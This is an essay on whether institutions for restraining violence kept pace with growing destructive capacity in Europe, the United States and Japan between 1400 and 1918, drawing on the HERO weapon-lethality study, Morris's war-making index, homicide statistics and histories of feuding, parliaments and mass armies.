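# Whether governance institutions kept pace with destructive capacity: the historical evidence

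## Measuring destructive capacity and the speed of institutions

Destructive capacity is how much killing and damage a state, a group or a single person could do with the weapons available, whether or not they use them. It has grown enormously since 1400, when gunpowder was still a minor weapon on European battlefields, and it has grown fastest since 1900. Over the same six centuries, people built institutions to restrain violence, including courts that bind rulers, parliaments that control armies, elections, and treaties on weapons. The historical question is whether those institutions improved fast enough to contain the weapons, and how long they took to respond to new ones.

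The worry that governance institutions were too slow is older than the atomic bomb. In *Icarus or The Future of Science*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) compared humans to dogs, which overeat because they have inherited the wolf's fierce appetite but no longer have to work for their food. He thought humans were in the same position towards fighting, since science had made the instinct for rivalry far easier to indulge without weakening it. He concluded that science "threatens to cause the destruction of our civilization". He expected little from existing institutions. Parliament had won control of the English army in 1688, but he thought this worked only while members of Parliament and army officers came from the same class, and he called constitutional control over armaments a principle that was fast becoming obsolete. The only remedy he saw was a world government, which he expected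 somebody to impose by force.

Albert Einstein addressed the same theme in May 1946, nine months after Hiroshima, in a telegram to several hundred prominent Americans. Open Culture's *Albert Einstein Appears in Remarkably Colorized Video* (2023) quotes its best-known line: "The unleashed power of the atom has changed everything save our modes of thinking". Einstein also chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists (1947), which wrote in a fundraising letter that there was no atomic secret to keep and no defence to build, so control could come only from the understanding and insistence of the world's peoples. The scientists were relying on something like democracy to provide that control, whereas Russell had relied on conquest. All of them assumed that destructive power was growing rapidly while restraint barely changed. Checking that historical claim requires a definition of restraint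 and some measure of power.

### Four kinds of institution

A governance institution is a lasting set of rules, with bodies that apply them, that limits who may use force, how they may use it, and whose consent they need. Four kinds apply to weapons.

Under the rule of law, known rules applied by courts bind rulers and subjects alike. This depends on a monopoly of force, meaning that the state alone may lawfully use or license violence in its territory, because courts can do little about nobles who have their own cannon.

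The separation of powers divides authority among legislature, executive and courts so that none can act unchecked. In military matters, this usually means that whoever commands the army must ask another branch to fund it.

Democracy lets people choose and remove their rulers in competitive elections. It restrains war to the extent that voters dislike war or its costs, which they do not always do.

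Arms control consists of agreed or tacit limits between states on making, holding, spreading or using weapons. No court has the power to enforce these limits, so they depend heavily on verification, the means by which each party checks that the others comply.

The rule of law, the separation of powers and democracy operate within a state and do not limit a rival's arsenal. A country could have all three working well and still run an unlimited arms race, while two dictatorships without independent courts or elections can sign an arms treaty and keep it. Domestic institutions may well have improved while international ones did not, or the other way round, and a single verdict covering all three and arms treaties would hide this.

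### Scoring weapons: the HERO study

In 1964 the US Army was trying to work out how to fight with tactical nuclear weapons, and it commissioned a history of how earlier armies had coped with sudden increases in killing power. The result was the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), generally known as the HERO study. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality*, 21 authors wrote 58 case studies for it, and the soldier and historian Trevor Dupuy brought them together in the final report.

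HERO picked out 18 major advances in lethality. Four belong to the age of muscle: the long Macedonian pike, the Roman short sword, the English longbow and the Mongol bow. Four belong to the age of gunpowder: the first cannon, the arquebus (an early handgun), the improved muskets and artillery of the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus, and the flintlock musket with bayonet. The other ten are the conoidal rifle bullet, the breech-loading rifle, breech-loading field artillery, the machine gun, the high-explosive shell, the bolt-operated magazine rifle, the tank, the fighter-bomber, the ballistic missile and the atomic bomb. The first eight appeared over about two thousand years, and the last ten over about a century, ending in 1945.

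Dupuy then gave each weapon a lethality score. For most weapons he multiplied six numbers: strikes per hour, targets per strike, the chance that a hit puts a man out of action, a range factor, accuracy and reliability. The range factor is 1 plus the square root of the effective range in thousands of yards, so it is 1 for a sword and about 1.8 for a gun that reaches 600 yards. Tanks and aircraft score extra for speed and for surviving hits. A swordsman strikes 100 blows an hour, one in five of which disables somebody, and the other factors are all 1, so the sword scores 20. The longbow scores 100 × 1 × 0.3 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 34. The First World War machine gun fires 16,000 rounds an hour and scores more than 12,000.

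| Weapon | Lethality score |
|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 |
| Longbow | 34 |
| Arquebus | 10 |
| 18th-century flintlock | 47 |
| Mid-19th-century rifle with conoidal bullet | 154 |
| First World War machine gun | 12,730 |
| French 75 mm gun | 340,000 |
| Second World War fighter-bomber | 3,037,900 |
| 20-kiloton nuclear airburst | 48,550,000 |
| One-megaton nuclear airburst | 661,500,000 |

The first practical handgun scores half as much as a sword. Three centuries of development raised the infantry score to 47, a little more than twice the sword's, and after that the scores rise very quickly.

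These scores are artificial upper limits. Dupuy assumed a target of men packed together at four square feet each, which inflates the scores of explosive weapons, and for nuclear weapons he counted only blast, leaving out heat and radiation. Several of the inputs are guesses that he labelled arbitrary. Real armies also learned to spread out. By HERO's own figures, 21.3 of every 1,000 American soldiers were killed in action per year in the Civil War, 12.0 in the First World War and fewer still in the Second, although weapons had become hundreds or thousands of times more lethal on paper. Casualties among soldiers can therefore fall while destructive capacity rises sharply, without any law or treaty being responsible, but cities cannot spread out in the same way.

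HERO also measured how long armies took to adopt a weapon after its first workable model appeared, and then to assimilate it, meaning to develop tactics and organisation that made proper use of it. According to the report's summary, adoption took 15 to 20 years, because armies had old stocks to use up and senior officers attached to the weapons of the last war. The numbered conclusions apply the same figure to a slightly different interval, from the end of a major war to the appearance of new weapons, so it is best treated as approximate. Assimilation took about 20 years more, and this lag did not shrink over the century before 1964 even though inventions were coming faster. The modern machine gun dates from the 1880s, but by HERO's account the German army was the first to fit it into a system that worked, in 1918.

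If armies, which want new weapons and have money to spend on them, need most of 40 years to absorb one, then a parliament or peace conference that takes 20 years to regulate it is not obviously slow. For most of history, armies' slow adoption of new weapons gave lawmakers time to regulate them. The atomic bomb removed that delay. HERO regarded it as the only weapon to have shifted the balance of power by its mere existence, before anyone had worked out how to use it on a battlefield.

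### Scoring societies: Morris's index

A lethality score describes one weapon in ideal conditions. In *Social Development*, the historian Ian Morris (2010) scored whole societies instead, as part of an index comparing East and West since the Ice Age. He measured war-making capacity, the destructive power available to a society, as the number of fighters it can field, adjusted for the range and force of their weapons, how fast they can deploy, their defences and their supply. He gave the maximum of 250 points to the West in 2000, in practice the United States, and worked backwards in time from there.

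| Date | Western war-making score | Approximate doubling time over the preceding century |
|---|---|---|
| Augustan Rome (1 BCE/CE) | 0.12 | |
| 1500 | 0.13 | |
| 1600 | 0.18 | 210 years |
| 1700 | 0.35 | 100 years |
| 1800 | 0.5 | 190 years |
| 1900 | 5 | 30 years |
| 2000 | 250 | 18 years |

In 1500, Europe's score had only just returned to its level under Augustus after a long slump. It then rose from 0.13 to 5 by 1900, a factor of about 38. That is 5.3 doublings in 400 years, or about one every 76 years. Between 1900 and 2000 it rose by a factor of 50, which is 5.6 doublings, or about one every 18 years.

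Morris called his score for 1900 "no more than a guesstimate". He thought a ratio of 100 to 1 between 2000 and 1900 just as plausible as his 50 to 1, and he was prepared to consider 25 to 1. Those alternatives give a twentieth-century doubling time of anywhere from 15 to 22 years. He derived the earlier scores by judging how much capacity grew in each century and working backwards from 1900. He allowed that nineteenth-century growth could easily have been twentyfold instead of the tenfold he used, which would cut the 76 years to about 64. The individual scores are therefore uncertain, but any choice within his ranges still gives slow growth to 1800, fast growth in the nineteenth century and very fast growth in the twentieth.

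The twentieth-century figure may understate the growth in killing power alone. By Morris's scores, the West in 2000 was about 2,000 times as powerful as Rome, whereas Dupuy's score for a one-megaton bomb is 33 million times his score for a sword. Morris also counts logistics, training and ships, which improved much less than warheads did. The growth was uneven too. The US Eighth Air Force dropped 700,000 tons of explosive on Germany in three years of bombing, and in 1961 the Soviet Union tested a single bomb with a yield equivalent to at least 50 million tons of TNT.

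Both measures also describe only what armies could do. They don't cover what a handful of people could do with dynamite or a pathogen, which is the problem that rules inside a state mostly have to deal with. And they measure capacity rather than harm. Scholars use statistics of war deaths to debate the separate question of whether people actually killed one another at a higher rate.

### Four tests, and two meanings of "fast enough"

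No index like Morris's exists for institutions, so no one can say that the rule of law doubled between two dates. Historians can instead take weapons one at a time and ask the same questions about each.

Time to first rule is the number of years from a weapon's first working demonstration or use to the first formal rule on it. This is easy to date but can mislead, because a rule can exist without being followed. HERO mentions a medieval papal edict against using the crossbow on Christians, but Christian armies kept the weapon anyway. According to Morris, Venice decided to replace its crossbows with guns only in 1490.

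Time to effective rule is the time from the same starting point to a rule that the main holders of the weapon obeyed when obeying put them at a disadvantage. The disadvantage matters most here, because a government that renounces a weapon it never wanted has not restrained itself.

The harm done meanwhile is the death and damage the weapon caused before an effective rule was in place. Forty years without a rule is a much worse failing if the weapon killed millions in that time than if hardly anyone used it.

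The final question is whether the rule held under stress. A government may obey a burdensome rule for a decade, or even through one crisis, and then drop it in a war, after a change of regime, or because it suspects a rival of cheating.

How quickly lawmakers seem to respond to a weapon depends on the starting date. The British officer Patrick Ferguson built a serviceable breech-loading rifle in 1776, but according to HERO, breech-loaders did not replace muzzle-loaders until the war of 1866. Lawmakers therefore look 90 years faster when the count starts at general use instead of at the prototype. Counting from the first working demonstration is stricter. The choice barely matters for nuclear weapons, because their first test and first use were only a few weeks apart.

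"Fast enough" can mean that rules grow as fast as capacity does. On Morris's scores, this standard has become much harder to meet over time. Suppose that an effective rule takes 40 years, about as long as the armies HERO studied took to master a weapon. In that time, Western war-making capacity would have grown by about a fifth between 1500 and 1800, two and a half times in the nineteenth century, and nearly fivefold in the twentieth. Institutions working at an unchanged speed would have fallen further behind.

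Keeping pace can also mean that rules arrive before irreparable harm. A rule may trail the weapon for decades and still meet this standard, but a single failure breaks it, and no later improvement makes up for that. Russell and Einstein had this kind of failure in mind. The standard is hard to apply because nobody knows how much harm is irreparable. The military historian Theodore Ropp, in an annex to the HERO study, admitted that very little is known about how much punishment a modern industrial society can take and survive. It is also hard to know why a disaster never happened, since rules, fear or luck may have prevented it. Containment means that rules kept the harm far below what the weapon made possible. Showing that for any particular weapon takes evidence that somebody had a reason to use it, was able to, and held back because of a rule.

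## Gunpowder and the end of private war, 1400–1700

The best-known early attempt to ban a weapon came in April 1139, when Pope Innocent II held the Second Lateran Council in Rome. At least 500 churchmen attended, according to EWTN's *History and Text*. Canon 29 of the council's rules, reprinted in Fordham's *Tenth Ecumenical Council*, forbade the use of crossbowmen and archers against Christians, on pain of exclusion from the Church. The ban did not cover non-Christians, and armies kept shooting at Christians anyway. Sixty years later, a crossbow bolt killed Richard I of England while he besieged a castle in France.

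Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, examine why some weapon bans hold and others fail. They count the crossbow and the early firearm among the weapons that rulers tried to control because they threatened the social order, since a commoner with a few weeks' training could kill a knight. In their account, a ban has to overcome the weapon's military value, which was high for the crossbow. It also needs the fear of reprisal in kind, which they think restrains armies in battle far more than disapproval does. Excommunication did not create that fear. The formal ban on the crossbow was never effective, and the weapon left European battlefields only when guns replaced it.

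Rulers wanted cannon for themselves and set out to stop anyone else in their territory from using force on a large scale.

### How cannon and taxes disarmed the nobles

In 1400 a nobleman with a stone castle and a few dozen men could defy his prince. Hillay Zmora's *The Feud in Early Modern Germany* quotes the French diplomat Philippe de Commynes, who marvelled that a German with a small castle on a rock and twenty or thirty horsemen would attack a duke. An army usually had to starve out such a castle, which could take months, so princes often preferred to negotiate.

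Cannon removed much of that protection. Medieval builders had made castle walls tall and thin to stop men with ladders, and by the later fifteenth century good guns could break such walls in days or weeks. But a siege train needed founders, gunners, powder and many horses, and few noblemen could pay for one. In 1486 the Elector Palatine, one of the leading German princes, moved against the lords of Geroldseck, who had not met their obligations to him. According to Seelbach Online's *Siege*, a local history page whose figures may be too high, he brought about 8,000 men, 200 arquebuses and 87 artillery pieces against the family's castle. Nobles could respond with lower, thicker walls and gun towers, but these cost more than the old ones.

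Rulers who wanted guns needed regular taxes. Around 1440 Charles VII of France forbade lords to raise soldiers without his permission, and within a few years he was using a yearly tax, the taille, to keep paid cavalry companies in peacetime. A king with permanent troops could force people to pay taxes, then use the money to buy more guns and hire more troops. Nobles who could no longer hold their castles against the king had more to gain from serving as officers in his army than from fighting private wars.

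The sociologist Charles Tilly turned this sequence into a general theory, which he summed up in 1975 as "War made the state, and the state made war". On his account, states were almost always an unintended result of rulers trying to beat their rivals. Rulers needed men and money to fight, so they hired tax collectors, clerks and judges, bargained with subjects who resisted, and crushed or bought off armed competitors at home. The offices outlasted the wars and let rulers fight bigger ones. In a 1985 essay he compared the process to a protection racket, because the rulers selling protection were often the source of the danger.

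If Tilly is right, the same process increased destructive capacity abroad and restraint at home. Rulers who had a monopoly of force in their territory could suppress private armies, but they had gained that monopoly by becoming better at war. His theory fits France well but Germany less well, because the German ban on private war came from a bargain among hundreds of rulers, most of whom kept their own soldiers.

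### The feud and the peace of 1495

Germany belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of principalities, bishoprics, lordships and free cities under an elected monarch. German nobles settled many disputes by private war, or feud (*Fehde*). This looked like robbery to outsiders, and one Roman cardinal complained that "all Germany is a gang of bandits".

In 1939 the Austrian historian Otto Brunner argued that outsiders had misunderstood the feud. As Zmora explains, Brunner saw it as a lawful way to pursue a claim, provided that the nobleman first tried to settle peacefully and then sent a formal letter of defiance before attacking. He would then burn and plunder his opponent's villages and carry off peasants for ransom until the other side agreed to terms. Gadi Algazi, Brunner's most systematic critic, pointed out that although the lords quarrelled, the victims were almost always peasants,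 who then needed a lord to protect them from other lords. Algazi likened this to the protection sold by the Mafia. The rules did not always limit the violence. In the feud over the town of Soest in the 1440s, noble feuders committed rape and appealed to the customs of feuding to justify it.

Brunner was probably right that contemporaries thought feuding lawful, and Algazi was probably right that it was a way of living off other people's peasants. In his earlier book, *State and nobility in early modern Germany* (1998), Zmora found that feuds in Franconia grew partly out of state-building, as princes expanded their territories and nobles competed for position, so states did not simply suppress feuds.

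According to Baumbach's *Ewiger Landfrieden 1495*, temporary bans on feuding had appeared several times since 1467, and the assembly at Worms made them permanent for the first time in August 1495. In the text of this Perpetual Public Peace, translated in Brady's *Documents on the Reform of the Empire*, King Maximilian I forbade everyone, whatever their rank, to wage war on, rob or besiege anyone else, or to shelter people who did. Anybody with a quarrel had to take it to court. A violator became an outlaw whom anyone could seize without penalty, his alliances were void, and he lost his fiefs for life. Maximilian also ordered the arrest of soldiers who had no lord, which suggests that many hired fighters were roaming the country.

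The same assembly created the Imperial Chamber Court to replace the feud. Ranieri's *Reichskammergericht (Imperial Chamber Court)* (2012) describes it as a supreme court independent of the emperor. The emperor appointed its judges, but from 1507 the Estates (the princes, nobles and cities with a voice in imperial affairs) put forward the candidates. An imperial prosecutor or the victim could bring a case against anyone who broke the peace. The court also heard civil appeals from lower courts and could step in where a local court refused or delayed justice. Subjects also sued their own rulers there, which held princes to a law above their own, though these cases were slow and often ended in a settlement.

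The imperial court had no troops to enforce its judgments. Under the 1495 law, people in the neighbourhood had to chase a peace-breaker "as though the injury were their own". If the peace-breaker had a fortress, the chief judge was to take the matter to the king and the annual assembly, which would send help. Maximilian had tried to fund the Empire directly with a new property tax, the Common Penny, of half a florin per 500 florins, or 0.1 per cent. According to Brady, the Empire last renewed the tax in 1544 and then abandoned it. Without a regular income, the Empire could not build an army like the French king's, so enforcement fell to the princes and their leagues.

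Princes in the Holy Roman Empire enforced the ban on feuding when it suited them. In August 1522 the knight Franz von Sickingen, notorious for his feuds, led a revolt of knights and attacked the city of Trier. The attack failed, and he retreated to his castle at Nanstein, which had one of the strongest gun towers of its day, according to Burgenlandschaft Pfalz's *Welcome to Nanstein castle an palace ruins*. Three princes followed him with heavier guns. They destroyed his defences, and he died of his wounds in May 1523, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Knights' Revolt*. That year the Swabian League, an alliance of southern princes, nobles and cities, also marched on feuding knights in Franconia and burned their castles. Close (2021) counts the League's army among the most effective the Empire had seen.

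Even so, feuding took a long time to die out. Carroll (2023), in *Rethinking the Feud*, finds that it was still widespread at the end of the sixteenth century. A quiet spell followed the religious peace of 1555, but elite violence surged in the third quarter of the century and peaked only in the 1610s. The nobles' adoption of duelling was probably part of the same rise. People went to court much more often after 1555, which Carroll reads as a sign of growing conflict rather than of the new system's success. He thinks that elite violence came under control only in the early eighteenth century. The permanent ban came 28 years after the first temporary one, and general obedience took more than 200 years after that.

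### Homicide since the Middle Ages

If courts and princes were taking over from feuding nobles, ordinary killing might have fallen as well. The criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003) tested this in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* by collecting about 390 local estimates of homicide before modern statistics, from more than ninety publications. The estimates are based mostly on coroners' inquests, trials and lists of banished killers. Historians divide the number of killings a year in a place by its estimated population to get a rate per 100,000 people. In 1278, judges recorded 145 homicides in London over the previous 25 years. That is about six a year among some 40,000 inhabitants, or a rate of 15.

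| Period | Average homicides per 100,000 a year | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 32 | 76 |
| 15th century | 41 | 25 |
| 16th century | 19 | 76 |
| 17th century | 11 | 107 |
| 18th century | 3.2 | 65 |
| 19th century | 2.6 | mostly national statistics |
| 20th century | 1.4 | national statistics |

Violence began to decline first in England and the Low Countries, then in Sweden in the seventeenth century, and in much of Italy only in the nineteenth. Nobles seem to have given up violence faster than other people, and fights between men in public became rarer.

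The homicide figures have serious weaknesses. In Amsterdam perhaps one homicide in ten led to a trial, so court records can miss most killings. English records have a gap from the late fourteenth to the mid-sixteenth century, when the decline may have started. Historians who later rechecked the medieval sources found that researchers had tended to trust high numbers and discard low ones. The rate of 110 per 100,000 for Oxford in the 1340s rests on four years of six or seven killings each in a town of about 6,000 people. The historian who calculated it left out two years with fewer killings. A rate of 20 for medieval Nuremberg falls to about 7.5 if the average includes years with no recorded killings. These critics still accept that homicide fell during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries in places with good records, such as Stockholm and Amsterdam. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates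 across Western Europe* (2026), which uses Eisner's later series, plots each early estimate at the midpoint of its period, which makes the medieval part of the curve look more exact than it is.

It is less clear that the state caused the fall in homicide. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued that as kings took control of violence and nobles became courtiers, people learned to control themselves, and the habit spread down through society. Changes in the law fit his theory. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher who stabbed another for insulting his family paid a fine and remained respectable. By the end of the sixteenth century, judges across much of Europe were punishing such killings as crimes instead of reconciling the families. But Eisner lists cases that fit the theory poorly. Homicide fell early in the Low Countries, which had no strong central government. Italian cities had one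 policeman for every 145 to 800 inhabitants, yet killings there continued. He suggests that trust in the state mattered more than its power to coerce, and that Protestant discipline and a weakening code of honour also contributed. On this evidence, the state's monopoly of force was one cause among several.

### The Thirty Years' War and the Peace of Westphalia

In 1618 Protestant nobles in Bohemia rebelled against their Catholic Habsburg ruler. The war that followed drew in Denmark, Sweden, Spain and France and lasted until 1648, mostly on German soil. The Empire had a permanent public peace and a supreme court by then, but neither could stop the war, because the princes who were supposed to enforce the peace were breaking it. Rulers also hired much of their military force from contractors, who employed the kind of masterless soldiers the Empire had faced in 1495. One contractor, the Bohemian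 nobleman Albrecht von Wallenstein, raised whole armies and fed them by extorting money and food from the districts they occupied.

Historians estimate that the Thirty Years' War killed several million people, mostly through disease and hunger. Estimates of the share of the Empire's population that died vary widely, and recent ones tend to be lower than the third or more given in older German histories. Almost all are well above a tenth, but even a tenth would mean about 330 deaths per 100,000 people a year for thirty years, some thirty times the average homicide rate for that century. Eisner's average homicide rate fell from 41 per 100,000 in the fifteenth century to 11 in the seventeenth, saving 30 lives per 100,000 a year. At that rate, it would have taken more than three centuries to save as many people as the war killed. The comparison is rough because the war's toll includes deaths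 from disease and hunger, but the gap is far too large for better data to close.

The destruction in this period owed more to organisation than to any new weapon. By Ian Morris's scores, Western war-making capacity nearly tripled between 1500 and 1700, and much of that increase came from rulers learning to raise and keep larger armies.

The Peace of Westphalia, two treaties of October 1648, settled the religious question that had helped to start the Thirty Years' War. The treaties gave Calvinists the same legal standing as Lutherans and Catholics. They also fixed each territory's public worship largely by its position in 1624, so a prince who changed his faith could no longer make his subjects change theirs. They confirmed the princes' right to make alliances, provided these were not aimed at the emperor or the Empire. Parties to a dispute had to seek a friendly or legal settlement for three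 years. If that failed, the other signatories were to take up arms for the injured side.

Nobody agreed to limit the size of armies or what they could do. France and Spain went on fighting each other until 1659, and the collective guarantee never reliably checked a strong power. Westphalia left the Empire and its courts in place for another century and a half, so its reputation as the birth of a Europe of equal sovereign states is exaggerated. But the protection the Imperial Chamber Court could offer was limited. According to Ranieri, its judges fled Speyer near the end of the seventeenth century because the army of Louis XIV was coming. The court reopened in the small town of Wetzlar and sat there until the Empire ended in 1806.

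### Gun control in Tokugawa Japan

Guns reached Japan later, and its rulers controlled them for longer. Portuguese traders brought matchlocks, simple muzzle-loading guns, in 1543, in the middle of a long civil war. Japanese smiths soon made them in quantity, and warlords used them in large numbers. In 1588, 45 years after the first matchlocks arrived, Toyotomi Hideyoshi was close to uniting the country and ordered farmers to hand over their swords, spears, bows and guns. The Tokugawa family, who ruled as shoguns (military governors) from 1603, brought the main gunsmiths under official control, limited each lord's castles and forbade new ones. Guards at highway barriers looked for guns going towards the capital, Edo, and for women leaving it, because the shoguns kept the lords' wives there as hostages. In the 1680s officials surveyed the guns in the villages, confiscated some and licensed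 others.

The American writer Noel Perrin popularized this story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). In his telling, Japan had become one of the most heavily armed countries in the world and then went back to the sword, largely because the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, despised a weapon that let a peasant kill a swordsman. He presented it to readers in the nuclear age as proof that a society can abandon a weapon.

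Historians of Japan mostly agree that the country did not give up guns under the Tokugawa shogunate. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and samurai studied gunnery in special schools. David Howell showed that farmers held large numbers of guns, legally and otherwise, to shoot or scare off the boar and deer that ate their crops. But people had largely stopped using guns against each other. Even in protests against their lords, villagers generally left them at home.

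The Tokugawa case is one of regulation that comes close to containment, since the guns were there but people mostly did not turn them on each other. The regulation lasted about 250 years because one government had beaten all its rivals at home and had no serious enemy abroad. The shoguns did not need anyone else's agreement, and they lost nothing by letting their guns grow old. European kings could not do the same, because their neighbours kept buying better cannon. When American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports, the shogunate and the great lords began buying modern artillery and rifles, and by the 1860s they were using them on each other.

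## Parliaments, constitutions and mass armies, 1689–1918

Once a king had disarmed his nobles, he commanded the only large armed force in the country, and his subjects had little protection if he turned it on them. In England this became a pressing problem after 1660. Charles II kept 5,000 regular troops in peacetime on his own authority, and his brother James II raised the number to 30,000, as the American politician Alexander Hamilton later wrote in *The Federalist 26*. James was also a Catholic ruling a mostly Protestant country. Late in 1688 his Dutch son-in-law, William of Orange, invaded with an army, many of James's officers changed sides, and James fled to France.

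### Parliament's hold on the English army

Parliament offered the throne to William and his wife Mary along with a list of James's abuses, and in December 1689 it made the list law as the *Bill of Rights*. The list included James's standing army, meaning a permanent professional one. Under the sixth article, keeping such an army in the kingdom in peacetime without Parliament's consent "is against law". The king could still declare war and keep soldiers abroad.

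Parliament also needed a way to make the king comply. Officers had no clear legal power to court-martial soldiers in peacetime, and when troops mutinied at Ipswich in March 1689, Parliament quickly passed a Mutiny Act that allowed courts martial for mutiny and desertion. The Act ran for only about seven months, but Parliament kept renewing it, usually for a year at a time, and also voted the army's money yearly. A king who tried to rule without Parliament would soon have been unable to lawfully pay or punish his troops.

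Parliament's control of money mattered more than the Mutiny Act, which lapsed for several years after 1698 without the army falling apart. That control was tested in the winter of 1698–99, just after the Nine Years' War against France, when Parliament cut the army in England to 7,000 men and made William send his Dutch guards home. William expected another war with France, which did come, and he talked of giving up the throne, but he obeyed. An effective rule therefore took a little under 40 years to establish, counting from Charles II's first peacetime regiments, which is quick compared with the German ban on feuding.

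### The American war clause

The US Constitution, written in 1787, put similar limits into a single document. Congress alone can declare war and raise armies, and it cannot fund an army for more than two years at a time. The president commands the forces. An early draft gave Congress the power to "make" war, but the delegates changed this to "declare" so that a president could repel a sudden attack. Presidents after 1945 used this exception far more freely.

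Hamilton and James Madison defended the Constitution in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays. In *The Federalist 8* (1787), Hamilton predicted that if the states separated, the weaker ones would build standing armies to hold off their larger neighbours, who would then have to copy them. War, he wrote, tends "to increase the executive at the expence of the legislative authority". He argued that people who constantly need soldiers come to see them first as protectors, then as superiors and finally as masters. Britain had escaped this, in his view, because the sea and the navy made a large army at home unnecessary. He thought that Britain would have fallen under an absolute ruler if it had been on the Continent, and that a united America would be as safe as an island.

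Madison, in *The Federalist 41* (1788), was even more doubtful about what law could do. He thought a ban on peacetime armies made no sense unless Americans could also ban foreign ones. "It is in vain to oppose constitutional barriers to the impulse of self-preservation," he wrote, and he feared that each forced breach would set a precedent for unnecessary ones. He preferred a rule that the government could keep in a crisis, such as the two-year limit on army funding. When critics objected that the British voted on their army every year, Madison replied that Parliament did so by choice and could stop, whereas Congress could never exceed two years. The whole House of Representatives also faces election every two years, so voters can remove members who fund an army they dislike.

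The US Congress declared war on four occasions up to 1917, but it first had serious trouble with its constitutional power to do so in 1846. President James Polk sent troops into land that Mexico also claimed and, after fighting began, asked Congress to recognise a state of war. Two years later, after Congress had funded the war, the House voted that he had begun it unconstitutionally.

### Whether war built parliaments or destroyed them

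Hamilton thought war destroys legislatures. Charles Tilly's theory that war made the state suggests a more hopeful possibility, since rulers who need money have to bargain for it. Scholars have tested both ideas.

The sociologist Brian Downing took a position close to Hamilton's in *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992). He argued that medieval Western Europe already had the makings of liberal democracy in its representative assemblies (estates), local self-government and property rights. The expensive new warfare of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries strained these institutions. Where rulers had to pay for it by extracting the money from their own subjects, they crushed the estates and built a military bureaucracy.

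Brandenburg-Prussia is his clearest case. Its scattered territories lay on flat, exposed land, and foreign armies had ravaged them in the Thirty Years' War. In 1653 the estates of Brandenburg granted the Elector Frederick William several years' funding for an army, and in return he confirmed the nobles' power over their peasants. When war came again in 1655, he began to levy taxes without the estates' consent. The full estates never met again, and his war commissars grew into the central administration. In 1740 his great-grandson inherited an army of about 80,000 in a state of little more than two million people. England faced no comparable danger on land and still had its Parliament when it joined the big continental wars in the 1690s. It could then pay for them through trade and loans, and hire foreign troops to fight.

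According to a review in Chronicles, Downing argued that many Prussian nobles and townsmen backed absolutism because they believed the alternative was conquest. Poland's history partly supports that belief, since its nobles kept their liberties, refused to pay for a proper army and lost the whole country to their neighbours by 1795. But Downing's theory is hard to refute because it rests on only six cases and allows several explanations for exceptions. The Dutch Republic, for example, kept its assemblies despite a dangerous land frontier, which he could explain by Dutch wealth and allies.

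Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2023), in *Window of Opportunity*, used a much larger sample to study how parliaments began. They listed 44 European monarchies that existed in 1200 and dated the birth of each parliament to the year when townsmen without noble rank first joined a council that controlled taxes. This was 1188 for León, 1265 for England and 1302 for France. For the main analysis, they left out the seven monarchies that never had a parliament. They counted the conflicts each of the remaining 37 fought, from a list of 848 between 1000 and 1599, and compared each monarchy's more and less warlike periods, allowing for shocks that hit all of Europe in a given year.

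A monarchy that averaged one conflict a year over 25 years was 5.6 percentage points more likely to create a parliament in any given year than one that never fought. If the peaceful monarchy's chance was zero, the warlike one had a 76 per cent chance over the 25 years. That rate of conflict is very high, however, as the list contains about 1.4 conflicts a year for all of Europe. For a kingdom with one conflict every four years, the same arithmetic gives about a 30 per cent chance over 25 years.

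War had this effect only where rulers had already allowed towns to govern themselves. Kings without tax officials needed the towns to collect the money, and it was easier to bargain with them all together. Chinese emperors fought plenty of wars but had officials to collect taxes, so they had no reason to summon merchants. The study does not claim to prove that war caused parliaments, and its result loses statistical significance when the data are averaged by decade. How a parliament began is also little guide to whether it survived. *War and the Rise of Parliaments* (De Magalhaes and Giovannoni, 2022) uses yearly data from England, Castile, France and Portugal and finds that kings were more likely to call parliament after losing territory, though the effect lasted only about a year.

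Later wars mostly weakened parliaments. In *Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution* (2025), Cox, Dincecco and Onorato followed 101 territories in nine monarchies from 1500, when parliaments could refuse taxes but kings decided how to spend them. This often led to deadlock, which became more dangerous as wars grew more expensive. By 1789 the crown had taken over taxation in more than half of the territories, while parliaments had taken over spending in a tenth. Ten years of continuous war raised the yearly chance of a move to weaken parliament's tax power by 3.6 percentage points. The parliaments that gained power were in the northern Netherlands, England, Ireland and Scotland, after either the Dutch revolt or the revolution of 1688–89. Cox, Dincecco and Onorato argue that kings had the advantage because they could act alone and target their territories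 one at a time, while a parliament's defenders had to organise.

So Hamilton was right about most of Europe. War helped to create parliaments while kings depended on towns to collect taxes, and weakened them once kings no longer did. In England, war strengthened Parliament because a foreign army had just removed the king and his successor needed Parliament's money.

Parliament's control made the army safer for the English, but it also raised the money for much more war, because people pay taxes and lend more readily when their representatives control the spending. The radical writer Thomas Paine, quoted by Cox and his co-authors, called parliamentary government "the most productive machine for taxation ever invented".

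### Conscripts and railways

In August 1793 France was losing to a coalition of monarchies, and its revolutionary government declared a *levée en masse*, a call-up of the whole nation. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) dispute the view of many historians and political scientists that this moment began the age of mass armies. They collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and looked for sudden changes during wars.

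| Century | Average army of a great power at war | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and colleagues found no general jump in army size after 1789. French armies grew from 364,000 at their earlier peak in 1747 to 732,000 in 1794 and 800,000 in 1812, but Louis XIV had already fielded 362,000 in the 1690s. Napoleon also returned to an older form of conscription that let rich men pay substitutes to serve. The big jump came after 1859, when the French first made serious military use of railways, and wartime armies after that date were on average about two million men larger.

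Before railways, an army had to eat what it found or what wagons could bring, so a force of millions would have starved within days. Trains removed that limit. In one set of estimates, each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with 32,000 to 44,000 more soldiers, and controlling for track length removed most of the jump in army size after 1859.

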